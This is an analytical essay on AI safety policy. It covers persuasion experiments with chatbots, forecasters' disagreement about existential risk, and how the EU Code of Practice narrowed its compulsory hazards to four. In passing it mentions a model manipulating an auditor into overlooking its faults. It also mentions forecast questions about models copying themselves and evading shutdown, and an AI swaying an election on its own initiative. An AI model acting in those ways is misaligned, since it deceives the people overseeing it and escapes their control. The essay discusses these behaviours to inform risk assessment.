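After these conversations, people's opinions drift back towards where they started. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Giglietto, in a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, gives a similar figure, about a third, for the election studies. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

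A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Participants in these studies were paid, and conversations in the 2026 opinion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting. But they had already signed up for a survey, and people who ignore political messages on their phones may never start a conversation.

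A chatbot campaign's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose that in a country with 10 million voters, a campaign persuades 200,000 of them to discuss the election with a chatbot, and one in twenty changes their vote. That makes 10,000 votes, of which 4,000 remain if 40 per cent of the effect lasts until election day a month later. Each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between the two changes by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. To change the gap by a full point, the campaign would have to reach 2.5 million people, a quarter of all voters. If it held all the conversations in the last few days, before the effect faded, it would still need to reach a million.

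Effects of that size could decide a very close election, but they make it look unlikely that chatbots could produce a landslide, especially if both sides use them. The estimates could be too low if the effects of repeated conversations build on one another, which nobody has yet tested properly. They could also be too high. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election studies knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real political environments.

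Companies that run popular assistants have much less trouble reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A slightly biased assistant that people consult every day could reach far more voters than any campaign's text messages.

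The arithmetic also doesn't apply to the other half of the Code's definition, which concerns people who make high-stakes decisions. Someone trying to mislead a central banker needs only one conversation, and the false belief may only have to last an afternoon. The same is true of a model trying to get an auditor to overlook its faults, where manipulation becomes a path to loss of control. The experiments offer little guidance on these cases because their participants were members of the public with little at stake. Officials may be better informed, more suspicious, or too busy to read 294-word replies.

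Ethics limits how closely an experiment can reproduce the harm it studies. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because they could not justify causing real losses. Experiments can make the stakes somewhat more realistic, and King says the company is exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs. But researchers will always have to extrapolate from small, safe effects to large, dangerous ones.

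### What the results do to the argument for leaving manipulation out

The evidence now makes it difficult to argue, under OpenAI's five criteria, that AI persuasion is implausible or that it offers nothing beyond what people could already do. Researchers can also reliably measure a shift in opinion, but OpenAI's measurability criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. An attitude score taken straight after a chat is a poor guide to the damage done to a democracy.

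The experiments have changed the dispute over severity very little, because a developer that counts only deaths and financial losses can still leave manipulation out of its framework. They even strengthen the developer's case on the last criterion, since harm that mostly disappears within a year looks reparable. Someone worried about elections can accept the same follow-up data and answer that a vote takes place on one day and its result stands for years.

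Even where companies do list manipulation as a hazard, nobody has said what result would be too high. OpenAI's biology tests have numerical thresholds, but Google DeepMind's level for manipulation requires "substantial" change without saying what odds ratio would count. If a model multiplied the odds of a stronger belief by 4.76, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether that was close to the limit. Until a company sets such a number in advance, it has to rely on its own judgement to decide whether a result is too high, even when the experiment is excellent.

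### Testing the model or the deployed system

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some support in the data. The same AI lost its entire advantage over coached debaters when the researchers slowed and shortened its replies, and the speed and length of replies depend on the product as well as the model. Results also varied with the instructions, the subject and the country. A laboratory test of a model alone could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect on people who use it in an app. Influence operations also depend on fake accounts and distribution, and a developer can look for signs of these only while an operation is running.

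Monitoring can reveal that a group of accounts is producing propaganda, but not whether it changes readers' minds. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. For open models, tests before release are therefore the last chance to find out how persuasive they are, and the Llama result suggests that these tests should include deliberate attempts to make the model more persuasive.

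Testers can fairly easily measure some relevant properties of the model itself. They can check how many false claims it makes when it argues for a position, a number that varied widely between models in the 2026 experiments. They can also count how often it appeals to fear or guilt when it has a goal but no instruction to manipulate. Google DeepMind has used its studies with human participants to assess Gemini 3 Pro, so testing for manipulation is feasible for a large company, even if recruiting thousands of people for every new version would be slow.

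The two methods therefore complement each other, and OpenAI's case for monitoring is stronger than its case for using monitoring instead of tests. Neither method is enough if the developer itself is doing the persuading. Monitoring customers for misuse will not reveal a political slant that the company has put into its own assistant, and the company may never publish the tests it runs. Independent researchers could look for a slant by repeatedly questioning the released product, since the slant might come from hidden instructions the company added after testing the model.

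## Whether experts converge when they share evidence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of what happens when opponents work through the evidence together. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. In this method, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

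### Eight weeks of argument

The project grew out of a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the two groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.

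For the follow-up, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested some of them.

Over eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group listed them itself.

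They forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but persuasion explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, but the sceptics' mean forecast fell slightly.

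### The questions they thought would decide it

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their view of the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and a few that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the participants' view would be if it didn't.

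The table gives the median answers to six questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
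| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

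The METR question would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5 per cent. One typical pair shows why. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2 per cent and Yael, who was concerned, at 22.9 per cent. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake only to 0.22 per cent, widening the gap. If METR had found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4 per cent and Blake would barely move. Both thought this second outcome more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point on average. The narrowing comes mainly from concerned people lowering their estimates if METR doesn't find the abilities.

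A consistent sceptic must also think it unlikely that their estimate will rise many times over. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to ever reaching 1 per cent. If they thought a likely event would raise their estimate that far, their estimate should already be higher.

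For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not revise their estimate if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6 per cent. An answer to this question would on average widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10 per cent.

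If an AI swung an election on its own initiative, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe would rise tenfold, while the median concerned participant's would hardly change. The study asked only how such an event would affect that estimate, though someone worried about democracy would think it terrible in itself. Two people could agree completely on what the event implied about catastrophe and still disagree about whether a safety framework should cover elections.

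People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to news. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such events to raise their estimate to 37 per cent, but after about an hour's thought the figure was 17 per cent, below the group's starting estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that concerned participants often expected particular new policies to make little difference, although several lowered their forecasts during the project because of attention from policymakers.

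### What lay underneath

The two groups agreed on much more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 per cent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned a 40 per cent chance, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. They differed mostly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

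Developers and regulators can disagree about which hazards to list simply because they expect them at different times. For example, Anthropic's proposal for federal rules covers only harms that frontier AI may plausibly enable soon. A regulator who expected a danger in five years and a developer who expected it in fifty could both apply that test honestly and disagree about whether to include it.

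The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong before humanity died out and multiplied their small probabilities, while concerned participants listed the many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Concerned participants also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than sceptics, who distrusted them and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

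Some of the gap may come from disagreement about what a probability should express. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a six-sided die with a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. The paper argues that ignorance matters more than chance in AI risk, so a single probability is not always the best guide for decision-makers. Someone who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a much lower number than someone who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out. OpenAI took the second approach when it tightened security around Astra.

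### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

A more hopeful explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off, and the other saw it as a potential agent that would develop its own drives. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform people) well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

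Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with one central concept, that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. It accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

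Field also had participants read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None of the texts shifted opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. But the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent much longer on the subject, a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

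*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It concluded that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morality, so evidence should be more useful. But the study mapped arguments within each topic, while disputes about scope are often about how to rank topics against each other, such as whether lost job interviews matter as much as a small chance of an epidemic.

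### Agreeing on measures

People who agree on a probability can still make different decisions if they weigh costs and losses differently. They can also make the same decision despite disagreeing on the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* quotes a sceptic who saw "no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity, because either risk would be far too high.

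Experts can also support the same measures while worrying about different hazards. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, CBRN weapons, and bias and discrimination. Their fields ranged from AI safety to discrimination. Three measures stood out. More than 60 per cent of the experts thought each would work against every kind of risk, and more than 40 per cent included it in their preferred combination of measures:

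- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70 to 91 per cent)
- assessing risks before deployment (70 to 86 per cent)
- having third parties audit models before deployment (62 to 87 per cent)

Political and legal theorists call it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites a paper that recommends seeking such agreements on AI policy. This approach suits measures that work the same way whatever the danger. Support for protecting whistleblowers, for example, ranged only from 66 to 75 per cent across the four risks. Support for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which requires the developer to know what to look for, varied more, from 51 to 84 per cent.

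The three most popular measures, like the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose, do not specify which risks a developer must assess. A company and a regulator could endorse all three and still disagree about whether the auditor should test for discrimination. The experts surveyed also had to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent supervision. Companies and regulators often disagree about those conditions in practice.

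### What a poor forecasting record changes

Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on a different question, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel answered it in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, though about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. AI progressed quickly in those months, which may have done more to bring the two groups together than eight weeks of debate did in 2023.

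However, the scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. The same panel still disagreed about a specific social harm, with about 68 per cent of the experts expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51 per cent of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters had good reason to revise their views. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. A follow-up that year found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to AI benchmark results that occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

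Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. His own forecast was bolder than most. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

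Given this record, everyone should be more skeptical when a hazard is left out on the grounds that models are still years away from enabling it. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress should expect dangerous abilities sooner than they otherwise would, and a developer that waits for clear signs of these abilities may have little time to build a test for them.

It is a much weaker reason to adopt the concerned group's view of what AI will do. Sceptics in 2023 already expected very capable AI this century but thought it would probably not kill everyone. Judging by their answers, AI success on novel mathematics problems by 2030 would have moved the median sceptic only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Company leaders' better record on the pace of progress is also no evidence that they are right to leave out discrimination or emotional dependence, because nobody has scored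 them on those harms.

Faster progress does not clearly favour a short list of hazards either. High benchmark scores may mean that dangers that depend on new abilities, such as cyberattacks and automated research, will arrive sooner than expected. But revenue is a rough sign of how much people use AI, and harms from widespread use, such as biased hiring decisions, could also arrive sooner.

### People with something to lose

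Few participants in these studies worked for AI companies or regulators. About 8 per cent of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey came from industry, as did 16 per cent of Field's. Participants estimated probabilities, stated beliefs or rated measures, and no fine or delayed release depended on their answers. People with no commercial or political stake would probably change their minds more easily, so the result of the 2023 collaboration makes it seem less likely that company staff and officials will converge by discussing the evidence. But the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and a typical company safety team and regulator may start much closer together.

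The participants also did not have to agree. They could finish the project with forecasts of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, whereas people drafting a code have to produce a single list of hazards even if none of them has changed their mind.

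## How the EU Code of Practice arrived at four hazards

The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice had to settle on a single list of hazards, even if their forecasts differed, and companies could still refuse to sign. They published three drafts before the final version of July 2025 and explained many of their changes as they went. Lawmakers, campaigners and developers responded publicly, so outsiders can follow the argument over scope in unusual detail.

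Article 56 of the AI Act calls for a code of practice. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a think tank's guide to the first draft, says the Code turns the Act's duties for general-purpose models into working rules. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), and nine of them led the work on the safety chapter. Their opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and they then received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second. They held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the rules.

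### From six hazards to four

In the table, "compulsory" means every signatory had to treat the hazard as a systemic risk. "Optional" means the text named the hazard but left each provider to decide whether it qualified.

| Hazard | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
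| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Within loss of control | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Sexual-abuse imagery | Left open | Optional | Optional | Optional |
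| Public mental health | Not named | Not named | Not named | Optional |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Optional |

The November draft was openly provisional. The drafters asked readers which criteria should define a systemic risk, which hazards deserved priority, and what to do about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent.

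In December, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reduced the six compulsory hazards to five by moving automated research into a category they called "loss of human oversight". They kept large-scale illegal discrimination, which they said could happen if many organisations used a model in high-stakes automated decisions, or if developers built products on it that all inherited the same illegal pattern. They excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression from the discrimination category.

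The drafters also published the criteria behind their choices. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The practical ones required that major international frameworks recognise the hazard, that model providers be able to assess it, and that someone had already shown how to assess at least part of it. In December the drafters evidently thought discrimination met these criteria well enough to make addressing it compulsory.

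Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same team, made discrimination an optional risk, listing "risk to non-discrimination" as one example of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The drafters said they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that some of the risks they had previously considered were serious but better dealt with by other laws. They also dropped the practical criteria, because these might change and might depend on a provider's circumstances. They based the change on a reading of the law and a view about who should act, and their explanation cites no new finding about how often models discriminate or how well anyone can test for it.

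The demotion also affected other requirements. The December draft would have required providers to define the level at which each systemic risk they identified became unacceptable. The March draft required this only for the four compulsory hazards, because respondents had said such levels might not suit the others. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a response from the European office of a digital rights organisation, pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected. The draft did not require them to check whether the provider had left any out.

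Manipulation stayed compulsory throughout, but its definition changed. The November version included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The December version gave large-scale election interference as an example. The March version covered models leading people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale, and didn't mention elections. The final definition covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and lists damage to democratic processes as a possible result. Some of what the lawmakers and campaigners wanted to protect therefore returned to the compulsory list as part of manipulation.

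### What "specific" means

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach widely or because they harm, or foreseeably could harm, people's health, safety, security or "fundamental rights", or society in general. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that companies build on it.

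The drafters applied the condition about capabilities to each risk separately. On this narrow reading, a risk can have a significant impact by harming fundamental rights, but it must also come from what the most advanced models can do. Help with designing a new pathogen probably meets that condition, while biased screening of job applications probably doesn't, because much weaker models are biased too.

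Two weeks after the March draft appeared, eight people who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council; and current and former members of parliament from four political groups. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the list of risks a covered model might pose. A model comes under the rules because of its capabilities or, in some cases, its reach. Its provider must then assess every kind of risk in the definition, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

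The lawmakers compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform qualifies by its size and must then examine a set range of harms. They wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of rights and democracy voluntary. They also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that under EU case law only the legislature can settle the essential rules of a subject, so a code of practice cannot narrow what the legislature agreed. They urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not respect the AI Act's core principles.

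Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants from one ethnic group lose 2 interviews per 100 applications to an old hiring model's bias, and that the model screens 500,000 of their applications a year. With a frontier model, they lose only 1 interview per 100, but it screens 10 million of their applications. The frontier model is less biased, yet the group loses 100,000 interviews a year to it, compared with 10,000 to the old model. On the narrow reading, the frontier model's provider can argue that the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since a weaker model has more of it. On the lawmakers' reading, the provider has to assess the risk of discrimination because its model is covered. The narrow reading could lead to the same result if employers adopted the frontier model because it was so capable. Its capabilities would then have caused its reach, and the larger harm would arguably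 be specific to them.

### Recital 110, for both sides

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. They help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. Both sides can find support in *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

The recital's examples of systemic risks include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Weak models can produce all of these. The recital also says that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach", so a risk can grow just because more people use a model. It then lists dangers that international approaches have identified, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also "harmful bias and discrimination", disinformation and harm to privacy.

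The recital's cautious wording helps the narrow reading. It describes systemic risks that models "could pose", which leaves room to ask whether a particular risk also meets the condition in Article 3(65). Most of the international concerns it lists involve misuse, control, weapons and hacking, which are close to the final four hazards. The final Code cites the recital as part of the basis for its compulsory hazards, but doesn't explain why they include manipulation but not discrimination, when the recital mentions both discrimination and disinformation.

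The next recital also supports both readings. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which is close to what the drafters maintained. But the same sentence allows a model to count as posing systemic risks because of its "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". If the Commission designated a model for its reach alone, then under a strict version of the narrow reading the provider could have to assess systemic risks even though no risks met the definition.

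CDT also found that a provider could have to report a rights violation that it was never required to look for. Providers must report serious incidents, and the Act counts infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights among them.

The narrow reading fits the definition better, because "specific" describes the risk in Article 3(65) and other articles decide which models the rules cover, but the lawmakers' reading fits the surrounding provisions better. The lawmakers' recollection of what they meant is useful evidence, but courts interpret the text that Parliament and the Council adopted, and eight negotiators can't speak for everyone who voted for it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

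Research on models only helps a little in deciding which hazards are "specific". CDT cites a study in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, so at least one form of discrimination can grow with scale. In the persuasion experiments, researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one, which suggests that manipulation depends less on scale. Both hazards would struggle to qualify if "specific" means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, and both could reasonably qualify if it means that the risk grows with capability. The drafters included manipulation and left out discrimination, so something other than the word "specific" must explain the difference.

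### The drafters' other reasons

One of those reasons was that other laws already covered the hazards they had made optional. They named the rest of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from abusing their position. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in all of them.

The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's frontier model must manage the tool's risks to fundamental rights. This duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. CDT argues that redesigning the tool is unlikely to remove bias that comes from the underlying model. The model's developer would have to check training data for bias only if it also provided the tool. Only public authorities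 and some private organisations must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

The toolmaker would also know little about the model. Under the March draft, developers had to document their measures for detecting bias but did not have to share them with the companies building on their models. CDT's case is strong here, because the Code relied on toolmakers to control a harm without giving them the relevant information. It is somewhat weaker on what toolmakers can do for themselves, since they can test the finished tool on matched applications and switch models if the results are bad.

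The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, concerns their main platform services, and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

The drafters also thought that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying every car that contains it, and that general-purpose models are the engines of thousands of applications. The comparison works well for defects in a model that carry over into the products built on it, such as bias against a dialect. It works less well for harms that depend mainly on how an employer uses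 a product, just as engine standards do little to prevent speeding.

The drafters' third reason was that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Virkkunen from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories, quotes this explanation and replies that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material.

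This helps explain why the EU's compulsory list looks so much like the companies' own. Building on existing frameworks has advantages, because companies already have staff and tests for those hazards. But a regulator that takes its list from the companies cannot use it to correct what they have left out. The similarity is also poor evidence that companies and regulators reached the same conclusions independently.

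The signatories suspected that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. A voluntary code does create that incentive. The published drafts can't show how much it mattered, because drafters who sincerely believed in the narrow reading would have produced the same list. It is also unknown which companies would have refused a code with compulsory discrimination tests, because the drafters never offered one.

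### A developer with a different short list

Campaigners wanted a longer compulsory list, but Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, wanted a shorter one. In *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the March draft, the company accepted cyberattacks as a compulsory hazard because developers can describe specifically how the harm could happen, measure the danger and reduce it. It wanted the other three to be optional, at least until a review in two years.

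On biological weapons, Hugging Face quoted a study that found no immediate risk from the language models of the time. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in online misinformation. It also objected that developers would decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, even where their commercial interests conflicted with public health. It called loss of control, as the draft defined it, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

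Hugging Face was mostly worried that small teams would struggle to comply. A large developer can run a test that loosely matches the name of a hazard and present the result, but a small team that publishes its work has no established scientific method for showing that it has done enough. The drafters had tried to reassure such teams by saying that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building systems that performed as well as the best.

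Later events have weakened some of Hugging Face's objections. OpenAI has since treated a model as highly capable in biology, and the persuasion experiments have supplied much of the evidence that Hugging Face found missing. Its objection to vague definitions has held up better, since no company has yet said how much manipulation would be too much. The comment also shows that developers disagreed with each other. Hugging Face thought that three of the hazards the largest companies take most seriously were speculative, and it wanted the Code to demand more public information about training data, energy use and evaluations.

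In a note in the December draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists of hazards might ultimately belong in its own guidelines. Its reason was that systemic risk is a fundamental term in the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The change would have made a public authority responsible for choosing the hazards. The list stayed in the Code, with an open-ended step in which each company makes part of the choice.

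### The compromise in the final text

The final Code keeps the four compulsory hazards but does more than the March draft to make providers look beyond them. Measure 2.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory to treat the four hazards as systemic risks of its model, without first checking whether they meet the definition. Signatories must also follow a separate process to find other systemic risks.

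That process starts from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1, which include risks to public health and to fundamental rights. The appendix gives examples that providers "will draw upon" when they compile their list. The examples include discrimination, privacy, sexual-abuse imagery, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and animal welfare. In March the drafters had offered a similar list for "potential consideration".

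The drafters made some other concessions between March and July. Providers must now consider whether a risk grows with the model's reach, a point the critics had stressed. The list of dangerous capabilities now includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But the drafters kept the condition at the centre of the dispute. The appendix still makes being "specific to high-impact capabilities" an essential characteristic of a systemic risk.

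### One hazard through the process

Public mental health is a good hazard to follow through these steps because the Code first names it in its final version. A provider might have a chatbot with tens of millions of European users, some of whom talk to it for hours every night and whose mental health seems to be getting worse.

The provider first lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It would struggle to justify leaving out mental health, which the appendix names. It must consider general research, what it has learned from monitoring its own and similar models, and reports of serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's panel of independent scientists sends it or publishes. This lets the AI Office bring a hazard to a provider's attention without rewriting the Code. The provider still has a lot of freedom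 over how hard to look, and it will learn far more from studying a large sample of long conversations than from reading a few articles.

The provider then analyses the nature and sources of the risk. The risk must have three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Chatbots have so many users that the provider could hardly deny that the harm might spread. The evidence needed to show that the harm is significant may not exist yet, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, rather than chatbots making people unhappy.

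The condition about capabilities leaves the most to the provider's judgment, and two companies could apply it differently to the same users and studies. One might reason that people also became dependent on companion apps built on much older models, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and end its assessment there. The other might reason that only an advanced model can remember a user's troubles, respond convincingly for months and become the person's main confidant, and so continue its assessment.

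The appendix lists six further characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, including speed, irreversibility and dependence on reach. Harm to mental health would score high on reach and probably low on speed. The Code doesn't specify how to weigh these characteristics or how strong the evidence must be. When in doubt, signatories must interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65), which the drafters and the lawmakers could not agree on.

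The Code's later steps, from writing scenarios to monitoring after release, apply only if the provider concludes that the risk is systemic. The regulator may still see the reasoning if the provider concludes otherwise, since the drafters noted in March that providers would have to document their selection of risks in their reports to the AI Office. An official who disagreed would be challenging a judgement that the Code asked the provider to make.

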